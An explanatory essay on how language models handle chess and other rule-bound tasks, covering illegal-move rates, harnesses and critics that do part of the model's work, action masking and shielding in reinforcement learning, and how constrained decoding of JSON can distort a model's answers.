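The best recent models nearly always move legally and play much better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Some of these ratings are still rough. Gemini 4 Carbon's is based on 13 games and could plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449.

If errors were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would complete about 92 percent of 40-move games without attempting an illegal move, and Claude Fable 5.2 about 48 percent. With one retry per move, even Claude Fable 5.2 would forfeit only about 1 percent of its games.

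Among models that rarely attempt illegal moves, the share of legal moves is a poor guide to playing strength. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro both make a legal first attempt 99.7 percent of the time, but their ratings are about 800 points apart. Among models that attempt illegal moves more often, forfeits also lower the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash rates no higher than the random player, probably because the random player never forfeits.

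Ratings from different leaderboards aren't interchangeable, because the opponents, scales and harnesses differ. ChessBenchLLM rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2037 with medium effort and 2178 with high effort. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports that the model was rated 1869 on another leaderboard in April 2026 and 1511 on the leaderboard of *LLM Chess* (2025), a framework in which models play a random opponent and a chess engine.

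Other tests of strength don't distinguish illegal moves from weak ones. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a model gets a position in FEN notation and has to find the single best move. Illegal and mediocre moves both count as wrong. Until Epoch AI changed its harness in October 2026, a response that hit the output limit before giving a move also counted as wrong.

### From legal moves to a model of the board

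Many people treat the legality of a model's moves as evidence of what happens inside it. The Spectator, reporting on the 2025 exhibition, called language models' "mental model" of the world deficient. On the forum Hacker News, by contrast, the user tromp quoted the argument that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct rarely suggests illegal moves, even late in the game, and that this requires "understanding" chess.

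An illegal move can come from a wrong representation of the board, a gap in the model's knowledge of the rules, an unlucky choice of token, or a format that the parser can't read. Token choice was more random in about 101 of Acher's 439 games, which used a temperature of 0.8. The rest used a temperature of zero, at which the model takes the most probable token. Acher calls the effect of temperature slight, but by the published counts, 29 percent of the games at 0.8 contained illegal output, compared with 12 percent of those at zero. The network was the same in both groups, so unless they differed in some other way, the extra errors don't show that it lacked a representation of the board. Kimi K2's repeated failures in the same position, with pieces misplaced in its comments, are better evidence of a wrong representation.

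What a legal move shows about a model depends on the information the harness supplied. ChessBenchLLM puts the current board in every prompt, so a model can play legally without keeping track of the game. Carlini and Acher gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct only the moves, so it had to work out a good deal about the board from them to play legally for 50 moves.

Memorised games can't explain this ability either. Acher started 73 games with ten random moves, which soon produced positions unlike those in recorded games, and the model made an illegal move in only two of them. Tromp proposed a harder test with 1,000 randomly generated legal positions. Many of these have few legal moves, so a player that relied on what is usually legal would often fail.

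Carlini found that the model's play depended on how it reached a position. Carlini took chess puzzles from real games and used a program to find other sequences of moves that led to the same positions. These sequences were legal but absurd, with players giving away queens for nothing. The model solved about half as many puzzles when it was given these sequences. Since the best move depends on the position, a player with a clear picture of the board should have done equally well.

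Carlini also gives another explanation. The model predicts text, and absurd moves suggest weak players, whose next move is likely to be weak too. When Carlini's prompt began with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model had Black make the same joke. The puzzle results don't show which explanation is right because Carlini counted both illegal moves and bad moves as failures. A separate count of illegal moves would have helped, because weak players' recorded moves are still legal. An increase in illegal moves would have suggested that the model was confused about the position.

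Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show that a model can produce legal sequences without a coherent map. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always chose possible turns. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained many streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. The models also produced far fewer valid routes when forced to take detours. Training on random routes, which cover more of the city than sensible ones, gave more accurate maps.

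The researchers also proposed two tests that apply to any setting with fixed rules. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should allow some continuations after one that it doesn't allow after the other. In chess, 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 and 1. Nf3 Nc6 2. e4 e5 lead to the same position, so the same moves are legal after both. A model might play Bb5 in either case and score 100 percent for legality, yet give a high probability to castling, which is illegal in this position, after only one of them. Someone would notice the error only by comparing all the moves to which the model gave a high probability, or if the model happened to choose castling.

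## Harnesses and action masks that do part of the player's work

When a harness rejects an illegal chess move, the model is told only that it has to choose again. Some harnesses help much more by listing every legal move, passing on a chess engine's evaluation, or running code that picks the move. Researchers can measure how much a model depends on this help by removing it and repeating the games.

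### A list of legal moves on request

In *LLM Chess*, the model plays Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. Each turn is a short conversation in which the model can get the board, get a list of the legal moves, or make a move. The model forfeits the game if it gives three unusable replies at one step of the conversation or takes ten steps without making a move. A win scores one point and a draw half a point.

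The researchers varied this harness for two reasoning models from 2025, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and OpenAI's o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort. The scores below are percentages of the possible points, from 30 games per setting.

| Setting | Grok 3 Mini (low) | o4-mini (low) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Legal moves always shown | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Board and legal moves always shown, moving is the only action | 71.7 | 96.7 |
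| Board in FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Board in FEN, no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |

When the board was given in FEN both times, removing the list lowered both models' scores, Grok's by 27 points and o4-mini's by 8. The paper's main text instead compares the results without the list to those from the standard harness. In that comparison, removing the list seems to have hurt Grok and helped o4-mini, and the paper suggests that some models may do better with their own reasoning. But o4-mini's apparent gain came from a change in notation. According to an appendix, the standard drawing of the board doesn't show whether a player may still castle, so the researchers switched to FEN when they took the list away.

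Thirty games is also a small sample. In a longer run of 74 games with the standard harness, o4-mini won 32, drew 41 and lost one. With results like these, a score from 30 games would fall within about 9 points of the long-run average 95 percent of the time, and two sets of 30 games could easily differ by 10 points. The fall of 8 points is therefore weak evidence that o4-mini needed the list. Grok's fall of 27 points is stronger evidence. Even if every game had ended in a win or a loss, which makes scores vary as much as possible, luck would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time.

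Without the list of legal moves, Grok had eight more losses than wins against an opponent that moved at random. With the standard harness, it lost only one game in 52. Random players rarely checkmate anyone, so most of the new losses were probably forfeits. The list had hidden how often Grok would have failed to find a legal move without it.

When the harness always showed the legal moves, o4-mini gained 20 points. The model could already ask for those moves, so gaining access to them doesn't explain the improvement. The researchers suggest that the models had trouble choosing among the three actions. Across a wider set of models, replies that the harness couldn't read as any action were more common than illegal moves. Some models asked for the list of legal moves and then chose a move that wasn't on it.

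A harness can supply this missing skill too. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 32.3 percent and finished only 62 percent of its games normally. The researchers then had DeepSeek-R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model without extended reasoning, propose replies for another GPT-4.1 model to combine. This system finished every game and scored 62.9 percent. When GPT-4.1-mini filled all the roles, it never won. The combined system therefore probably got its chess skill from DeepSeek-R1 and its readable replies from the other models.

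### A harness that the model writes

Lou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own legality checks for 145 text games, including chess, checkers and Sudoku. They deleted lists of available moves from the games' descriptions so that the code couldn't copy them. Each program's two main functions propose a legal move and test whether a given move is legal.

Each candidate program plays ten copies of the game at once, for up to 1,000 steps or until it makes an illegal move or crashes. Gemini then receives up to five of the failures and revises the code. It revises both functions if the test function accepted the illegal move, but only the proposing function if the test function correctly rejected it.

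The search keeps the old programs and uses Thompson sampling to choose which one to revise next. This method favours programs with a high share of legal moves but sometimes picks a less proven one. The search stops when every move is legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average for the 32 games that the researchers later used in matches, and 64 rounds for chess.

The finished code does a different share of the player's work in each version. In the version that Lou and colleagues tested most, the model proposes a move, the code checks whether it is legal, and if it isn't, the harness prompts the model again with a warning. In another version, the code generates a set of legal moves and the model ranks them. In the most extreme version, the code chooses the move and no language model runs during the game.

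Lou and colleagues report that the harness prevents all illegal moves in all 145 games, but this result comes from new test games in which the code also proposed the moves. When Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed the moves and the code only tested them, illegal moves still got through in 7 of 16 one-player games. In the Fifteen Puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles into order, 3.4 percent of moves were illegal, down from 15.3 percent without the harness. During the search, the function that tests moves had mostly checked moves from the function that proposes them, so it may never have been run on some of the mistakes that the model makes.

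Even so, the check helped. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with the harness won 56.3 percent of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2 percent. Pro, though, played without a harness to check that its moves were legal.

In the 16 one-player games, the harness raised Flash's average score from 0.673 to 0.745, where 1 is the maximum. Two thirds of this gain came from Peg Jump and Rush Hour, the two puzzles in which Flash had made the most illegal moves. That is what you'd expect if the check was responsible. But Flash also gained about 0.1 each in Lights Out and Secretary, where it had made no illegal moves even without the harness. Those gains were probably luck, since each score is an average of only 20 matches.

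### When the code replaces the player

For the version without a language model, Lou and colleagues changed the goal of the search. A program scored zero if it made an illegal move, and otherwise between 0.5 and 1, depending on how well it did in the game. After an average of 89 rounds, the programs averaged 0.870 across the 16 one-player games, compared with 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort.

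The code's lead is narrow, and the researchers ran GPT-5.2 at that setting only five times per game because of the cost. GPT-5.2 beat the code in five games, lost in three and tied in eight. It would also have had the higher average without Peg Jump, a puzzle in which the code scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.429, with 22 percent of its moves illegal.

In Minesweeper, the player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines, guided by numbers that count the mines nearby. The model Flash wrote a program that starts near the centre, uses the numbers to work out which squares must be safe, and estimates the risk of the others when it has to guess. The program scored 0.940. When Flash played directly, it scored 0.637, and 11 percent of its moves were illegal.

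Flash wrote every line of the code, which suggests that it knew how to play legally but failed to apply that knowledge from move to move, much as speakers in Chomsky's account know rules of grammar that they break when they talk. Peg Jump supports this reading. The search needed only one round to produce code that always made legal moves, yet about a third of Flash's own moves in that puzzle were illegal.

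Chess fits this reading less well. Over 64 rounds, the game software identified illegal moves, and the search kept the programs that made fewer of them. Much of the final program's accuracy may have come from that feedback. An experimenter could estimate how much by comparing the final program's score with the score of the first program the model writes, before it gets any feedback.

The programs also contain assumptions that the model never had to justify. The Minesweeper code assumes ten mines because that is a common setup. If a developer changed the number, the code would miscalculate some risks, whereas a model that read the new rules might adjust.

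A product built this way would show almost nothing about how Flash plays, because ordinary Python code would choose every move. That code would cost almost nothing to run, but it would be useless in any other game.

### Critics that supply the answer

The model can also still choose the moves while an outside program judges them and explains what is wrong. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general design of this kind, in which a language model suggests a plan and a set of "critics" evaluates it. Hard critics test correctness, and soft critics judge matters such as style. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise the model gets feedback and tries again.

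The critic's feedback can be a plain "try again", a list of faults, or a suggested alternative, with each contributing more to the final answer than the one before. Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee that an accepted plan is correct comes entirely from the critics, while the chance of finding such a plan depends on the model's suggestions.

GPT-4 alone solved about a third of a set of block-stacking puzzles. With feedback from VAL, a program that tests plans, it solved 82 percent within 15 rounds. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, it solved only about 10 percent, even with feedback. VAL worked as well as before, but the model now rarely suggested anything close to a workable plan.

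A poor critic can make a model's answers worse. In another experiment, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour, and then criticise its own answers. Its final answers were worse than its first ones because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them.

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, applied the design to 600 positions from chess puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves. Two of the four models, OpenLLaMA 3B and RedPajama 3B, were small general language models. The other two were versions of ChessGPT, which other researchers had made by training RedPajama further on chess games, puzzles and websites.

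Tang gave each model a single try, ten plain tries with the same prompt, or up to ten tries with critics. The table shows the percentage of positions in which a model produced at least one legal move, and at least one good one.

| Model | Legal: one try | Legal: ten tries | Legal: critics | Good: one try | Good: ten tries | Good: critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 5.5 | 51.5 | 81.3 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 12.1 |
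| RedPajama 3B | 19.3 | 50.8 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 21.2 |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 27.9 | 58.7 | 33.8 |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3 | 94.8 | 97.3 | 21.3 | 38.0 | 29.6 |

If RedPajama's tries were independent, ten of them would produce a legal move in 1 − 0.807¹⁰, or about 88 percent, of positions. The actual figure was 51 percent, which suggests that the model kept failing in the same positions. But Tang used a temperature of 0.7 for the ten tries and doesn't state one for the single try. If sampling at 0.7 had cut RedPajama's rate of legal moves to about 7 percent per try, ten independent tries would also give 51 percent.

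The evidence of repeated failure is firmer for ChessGPT-Chat. If each try had a 76.3 percent chance of producing a legal move, ten independent tries would all fail in less than one position in a million. All ten failed in about one position in 20. Temperature alone could explain this only if it had cut the model's rate of legal moves to about 26 percent.

With critics, RedPajama produced a legal move in 95.3 percent of positions, but this is weak evidence that it knows the rules. After an illegal move, the first critic's feedback lists every legal move in the position, so from the second try on, the model can copy one from its prompt.

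The second critic is the chess program Stockfish. It rejects any legal move that doesn't bring checkmate closer, and the feedback then lists the other legal moves. With this help, RedPajama found a good move in 21.2 percent of positions, compared with 2.0 percent in ten unaided tries. Tang says this approach gets much of the benefit of special training at a fraction of the cost.

Getting that score may not take any chess skill. One of the positions that Tang prints has 33 legal moves and another has 50. If only one move is good, a player that picks ten different moves at random will include it 30 percent of the time in the first position and 20 percent in the second. RedPajama's 21.2 percent is about what you'd expect from a program that guessed from the list of legal moves while Stockfish checked each guess.

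ChessGPT-Base shows the opposite pattern. It found a good move in 58.7 percent of positions with ten plain tries, but in only 33.8 percent with critics. Both figures count a position as solved if any try succeeds, so Stockfish picks out the good move in both cases. The difference must come from what the model reads between tries.

Tang suggests that critics help less when a model's training has already given it some of the engine's knowledge. This would explain a smaller gain, but not why feedback did worse than no feedback. Perhaps ChessGPT-Base already gives good moves a fair probability, so ten samples from the original prompt often include one. A long list of mostly bad moves could then make the model less likely to choose a good one. Testing critics that reject a move without listing the others would help settle the question, but Tang didn't do this.

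### What training with a mask leaves out

Training can also teach a model what a checker would otherwise supply. Tang trained a very small network, KinGPT, on about 13.4 million chess positions, each paired with its best move. KinGPT has less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) as RedPajama. Without any check, its best version produced a legal move in 99.5 percent of the 600 positions and a good one in 84.6 percent.

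An action mask during training can have the opposite effect, because an agent that never gets to make illegal moves has less need to learn which moves they are. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, show how this happens. In the type of training they studied, an agent tries actions and adjusts its network to make rewarded actions more likely. The network gives each action i a score, lᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

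pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ).

Suppose an agent has four actions with equal scores, so each has a probability p of 25 percent. The agent tries the first and gets a reward of 1. Training then raises the chosen action's score in proportion to 1 − p and lowers every other score in proportion to its own p. The four changes are +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

Now suppose the third action is illegal. The mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the formula turns scores into probabilities. The other three actions now have a probability of one third each, and the pushes become +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The third action's original score no longer affects the result, so training doesn't change it, whether it was high or low.

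An illegal move's score can still change indirectly, because the same network produces all the scores. If castling often leads to wins when it is legal, training will raise its score in those positions, and perhaps in similar positions where it is illegal. Training won't directly correct that second increase, because the mask removes the illegal move before the agent can try it.

Some masks do not have this effect. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, using a search that looked ahead from each position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero's network gave probabilities to 4,672 encoded moves, most of them illegal in any given position, and an action mask removed the illegal ones. The search also used the exact rules to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of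 a game.

AlphaZero's network learned to imitate the results of that search, in which illegal moves always had a probability of zero. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on these programs, explains that a network trained on such targets learns to avoid illegal moves. If it gives an illegal move a probability of 10 percent, training lowers that number toward zero. This works only if the programmer compares the network's output with the target before applying the mask. If the mask comes first, the illegal move already has a probability of zero, so training has no error to correct.

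DeepMind's later program MuZero had much less help from the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero masked illegal moves only at the root of the search, the actual position on the board. Further ahead, it relied on learned predictions of what each move would lead to. According to the paper, this works because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and Go.

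The mask at the root guaranteed that MuZero's moves were legal, so its games can't show how well it had learned the rules. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examines the search itself in Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row. Some of the move sequences MuZero imagined placed a stone on an occupied point, and others continued after the game was over. These impossible sequences became more common near the end of a game and in larger searches. MuZero still played well, partly because its estimates of who was winning stayed steady after the imagined game had ended.

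### Removing the mask after training

Huang and Ontañón tested what a masked agent had learned. Their agents played a simplified strategy game, earning points by sending a worker to collect resources and bring them back to base. For each command, the agent had to choose a square containing one of its units. Usually only two squares were valid, so the share of invalid choices grew with the size of the map. The mask ruled out those choices but allowed some other mistakes, such as moving in an impossible direction.

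They trained agents with the mask and then measured their play without it. Each game lasted at most 200 steps.

| Map | Points with the mask | Points without it | Invalid choices of unit per game, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150 |

All four agents scored the same with the mask, and an observer would have thought them equally good. Without it, the agents on the two largest maps lost more than half their points and spent most of their steps on commands that did nothing.

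Huang and Ontañón have a point when they stress that the agents still showed useful behaviour. On the largest map, about a quarter of the agent's choices of square were valid, compared with about 0.3 percent for random choices. The agent had learned something about where its units were, even though training never corrected it for choosing an empty square.

The researchers also trained agents without a mask, penalizing each invalid action. On the smallest map, an agent given a small penalty scored 40 points and made almost no invalid choices. On the larger maps, agents with penalties mostly learned to avoid invalid actions but scored one point or less, because valid actions were so rare that the agents hardly ever reached a reward. The agents trained with a mask had learned to do the task but knew little about which actions were valid.

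As a compromise, an agent can choose its actions with the mask but calculate its updates as if there were none, so that training also lowers the scores of invalid actions. With the mask on, agents trained this way scored about as well as agents trained with standard masking, or better, but their behaviour changed more abruptly during training. Huang and Ontañón removed the mask only from the agents trained with standard masking, so it is unclear whether the compromise agents would have performed better without it.

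Safety researchers in reinforcement learning use a similar device called a *shield*, which blocks actions that might lead to harm. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that applies a shield as an action mask at every step of training. In one test, an agent had to cross a slippery grid without falling into lava. An agent with a shield learned quickly and had few accidents, while one without a shield reached a reasonable score but kept having accidents throughout training.

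Those results describe the agent and the shield together. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports how agents performed without the shield. The agents controlled a snake that had to take the risk of getting close to a rival snake to cut it off. During training, shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. The researchers then ran each trained agent for 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

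All the agents did about equally well with the shield, but without it, the agent that had trained unshielded outperformed the others. Even the shielded agents that had been penalized 100 points every time the shield blocked an action hadn't learned to avoid danger as well as the unshielded agent, which had experienced the consequences of dangerous actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) warns that an agent will rely too much on a shield if developers switch it off suddenly, and proposes fading it out instead. At each step, the shield applies with a probability that falls as training goes on. The agent then makes a few unsafe choices while the shield still blocks most of them, so it can learn from the penalties before it has to act alone.

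## Constrained decoding and valid but wrong output

Masks work on text as well as on game moves. Many products pass a language model's output to another program, which can read it only in a fixed format. This is usually JSON, which stores data as text in named fields, such as `{"sentiment": "positive"}`. A missing brace or quotation mark can make the whole output unreadable to the program. Developers therefore write a *schema*, which lists the fields and the kinds of value each can have, and use constrained decoding to enforce it.

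Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out the procedure as a loop:

1. The model reads the prompt and the output so far, and scores every token in its vocabulary.
2. A program called a grammar engine works out which tokens could still lead to valid output.
3. The engine sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up until they add to one.
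4. The system picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the output and starts again, until it picks the token that marks the end.

The set of allowed tokens changes at every step. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a schema with one field, "value". The output can start with an opening brace, but after `{"val` another brace would make it invalid. OpenAI converts each schema into a grammar the first time a developer uses it, so that it can look up the allowed tokens quickly. This conversion can take up to a minute. Some engines, including the one in *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), also enforce rules about what a program means, such as type safety.

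Sometimes the schema allows only one continuation. In `{"sentiment": "positive"}`, for example, software could supply everything except the word "positive". An engine called Guidance skips the model at some of these points and inserts the text itself. On schemas for function calls, Geng and colleagues measured 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance and 15.4 for the model alone.

### Feasible mass

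*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *feasible mass* for the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens before masking. The mask changes nothing if the feasible mass is 1. If it is close to zero, the model would almost always have written something invalid, and rescaling magnifies the small probability it gave to the allowed tokens.

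Suppose a model classifying a customer's review gives 0.90 to "unclear", 0.06 to "positive" and 0.04 to "negative", but the schema allows only "positive" and "negative". The feasible mass, which is the total probability of the allowed labels, is 0.10. Constrained decoding divides by this total, which raises "positive" to 0.60 and "negative" to 0.40, so the output no longer shows the model's doubt. A second model that gave 0.60 and 0.40 from the start would produce the same output.

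With retries instead of a mask, the first model would need ten attempts per answer on average, and the log would contain nine rejections for every accepted label. The model needs only one attempt with the mask, so the log contains no rejections. A developer could find the problem by recording the feasible mass, or avoid it by adding "unclear" to the schema.

Reddy and colleagues measure the distortion at each step as log(1/α), where α is the feasible mass. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when α is 1 and about 2.3 in the review example. The distortions add up over the output, so a format with many tokens to which the model assigns low probability can change the model's behaviour a lot.

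A mask can make a model less accurate by excluding the words it would otherwise use. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". It was right 92.6 percent of the time, both without a mask and with one that allowed only those two labels. When the researchers kept the same prompt but used a mask that allowed only substitutes, such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell to 83.4 percent. Someone who saw only the one-word answers wouldn't know that the mask had caused some of the errors.

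A mask can also hide a difference between two models. On OpenAI's test of complicated schemas, gpt-4-0613 matched the schema less than 40 percent of the time. The newer gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI trained to understand such schemas, scored 93 percent without a mask and 100 percent with one.

In OpenAI's announcement, constrained decoding raised the newer model's score by 7 points, from 93 percent to 100. The older model scored under 40 percent, and the remaining gap of more than 53 points reflects differences between the two models, including the special training and anything else that had improved. OpenAI also offered the mask for function calls on the older model, gpt-4-0613. With the mask on, both models match the schema unless they refuse a request or run out of tokens, so a developer who tracked only validity would see no difference between them.

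### Why masking differs from discarding

For a single token, masking gives the same probabilities as discarding invalid outputs and trying again, but for longer outputs it usually doesn't. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that writes three binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The string must contain exactly one 1.

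Three strings are valid: 001, 010 and 100. The model gives each a probability of 1/8, so if the system discarded every invalid string, each valid one would turn up a third of the time. A mask allows either digit at the first step, because both can lead to a valid string. Half the outputs therefore start with 1 and must become 100. The other half are split evenly between 001 and 010.

| String | Model's probability | Feasible mass at each step | After masking | After discarding |
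|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 100 | 1/8 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In general, if the model gives a valid output z the probability P(z), discarding raises it to P(z)/V, where V is the total probability of all valid outputs. V is the same for every output, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Masking raises it to

P(z) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ),

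where the α's are the feasible masses on the way to z. This product differs from one output to another. Masking favours outputs that start in a way the model likes but then have to continue in a way it doesn't.

Real code has the same problem. In *AdapTrack*, Yongmin Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model to complete a program that calculates the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model assigned a probability of 57 percent to `matrix_rank`, a function that this version of PyTorch no longer had. It assigned 19 percent to the correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2 percent to `matrix_power`, which does something else.

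A mask that allowed only existing functions let the model start with `matrix` because `matrix_power` exists. After `matrix_`, the model gave 99.6 percent probability to `rank`, which the mask excluded, leaving `power` as the most likely token. The mask raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.2 to 58 percent, while that of the correct function rose only from 19 to 20 percent. The model's mistake was to prefer the outdated name `matrix_rank` to the correct name, which was its second choice, but a programmer who saw the result might conclude that it had confused rank with power.

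### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to discard invalid outputs and start again, but with a complicated schema almost every attempt may be invalid. AdapTrack backtracks instead. After it finds that `matrix_rank` is invalid, it recalculates the probability of starting with `matrix`, which falls from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. It then keeps `matrix` with probability 0.55/60.46, about 0.9 percent, and otherwise picks a different first token.

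Li and colleagues report gains of up to 361 percent over plain masking on a set of function names they designed to cause this problem. On real code that used the same functions, the largest gain was 39 percent. The largest gains were 8 percent on HumanEval and 6 percent on MBPP, two general sets of short programming problems. Distortion therefore seems severe in particular situations, such as renamed functions, and modest in ordinary programming.

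Dang and colleagues build on a method that writes several partial outputs in parallel. With plain masking, the method multiplies each partial output's weight by the feasible mass at every step, then copies the outputs with high weights and drops those with low weights. In the three-digit example, strings that start with 1 get half the weight of the others at the second step. This reduces their share from a half to the correct value of a third.

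The method needs many parallel outputs to work well, so Dang and colleagues try to choose better tokens from the start. They train a small statistical model to imitate the language model, then use it to estimate how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending. They also exclude any token after which the output could not finish within its length limit. Ordinary masks lack this rule, so a model can keep opening braces until it runs out of tokens.

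With four parallel outputs, ordinary masking produced valid JSON function calls 95.3 percent of the time, and the stricter mask did so 100 percent of the time. With 16 parallel outputs, the full method called the right function with the right arguments in 71.6 percent of cases, compared with 69.7 percent for ordinary masking. On database queries, the full method scored 69.1 percent with eight parallel outputs, and ordinary masking scored 67.2 percent. With only one output, the full method did worse, at 56.2 percent to ordinary masking's 59.8 percent. It also made generation 3 to 10 times slower than with no constraint, whereas ordinary masking adds about 8 percent to generation time.

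Reddy and colleagues propose draft-conditioned decoding, which changes the prompt but not the mask. The model first writes a draft without format constraints, then writes the final output under the mask with the draft in its prompt. Because the draft already contains an answer, the model gives more probability to the tokens that the format requires, which raises the feasible mass.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, this raised the share of valid and correct answers from 15.2 to 39.0 percent for a one-billion-parameter model. Across six models and four sets of problems, the average rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. Reduced distortion may not be the main cause of these gains, because a draft also lets the model work through the problem.

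One of the paper's examples suggests this. The model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 using a schema with a single field for the final answer. Plain masking produced 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. When the model wrote a draft first, it gave the right answer, 14. A person who had to answer without writing anything down might make the same mistake.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

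*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that language models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Will Kurt of dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, replied that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the drop. Reddy and colleagues put the losses in this and later studies at 10 to 30 percent.

Geng and colleagues reran three of the tasks with Kurt's prompts and Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. One task is to join the last letters of several names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" becomes "nrdn". The model scored 50.7 percent without a mask and between 51.2 and 54.0 percent with one, depending on the engine. On GSM8K, it scored 80.1 percent without a mask and between 81.6 and 83.8 percent with one. Guidance scored highest on all three tasks, though the Guidance project hosts the benchmark and so isn't a neutral party. No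 engine lowered the model's score on any task.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking can't lower the probability of the right answer if that answer is valid and the prompt and the model's reasoning are held fixed. By the formula for masking, the answer's probability becomes P(z) divided by a product of feasible masses. None of these masses is greater than 1, so the probability either stays the same or rises. In the matrix example, the correct function's probability rose from 19 to 20 percent, although a wrong function's rose far more.

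The proof fails if the constraint excludes the right answer. If the review in the earlier example really was unclear, the mask lowered the probability of a right answer from 90 percent to zero. The proof also doesn't cover a mask that changes the reasoning, which can happen when the model has to reason inside a JSON field. In the proof, a right answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, scored zero on GSM8K when Nguyen and colleagues asked for JSON without enforcing it, and 86.7 percent when they enforced it with a mask. The mask raised the score by making the answers readable to the parser, not by improving the model's maths. Without it, the parser could read only 0.2 percent of the answers. The parser rejected even correct JSON if the model had wrapped it in code-block marks, which a simple repair step could remove.

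The effect of the mask is easier to separate from that of the format in models that already write readable JSON without a mask. Nguyen and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on a harder version of the last-letter task with eight names. The model wrote readable JSON 97.6 percent of the time without a mask, but got no answers right with or without one. When it could reason in ordinary text and give only the answer in JSON, it scored 14.4 percent without a mask. Reasoning inside JSON therefore hurt this model even when no mask was used.

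The study divides constraints into three types. *Format constraints* fix only the structure of the output, and they help little when a model already follows that structure. *Validity constraints* use knowledge about the answer, such as the fact that four names must give four letters. *Reasoning constraints* control how the model works towards the answer.

Validity constraints gave the most consistent gains. Llama 3 8B scored 53.6 percent on the four-name task when it reasoned freely, and a format constraint left that unchanged. Requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0 percent. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". The constraint didn't let it stop after three letters, so it added the missing one. Part of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the constraint, because they specified the length of the answer.

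Forcing a model to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped on maths problems, but Qwen3.5-4B did 6.6 percent worse on problems from a 2026 competition. This kind of reasoning constraint helps if the lines of reasoning it excludes are mostly bad, and developers usually can't know in advance whether they are.

### Evidence that masks do harm

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found losses in small models of the kind that might run on a phone. Three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters answered simple questions about arithmetic, logic and similar topics. In one set of runs, the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it. Another set enforced a schema with a field for the answer.

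| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
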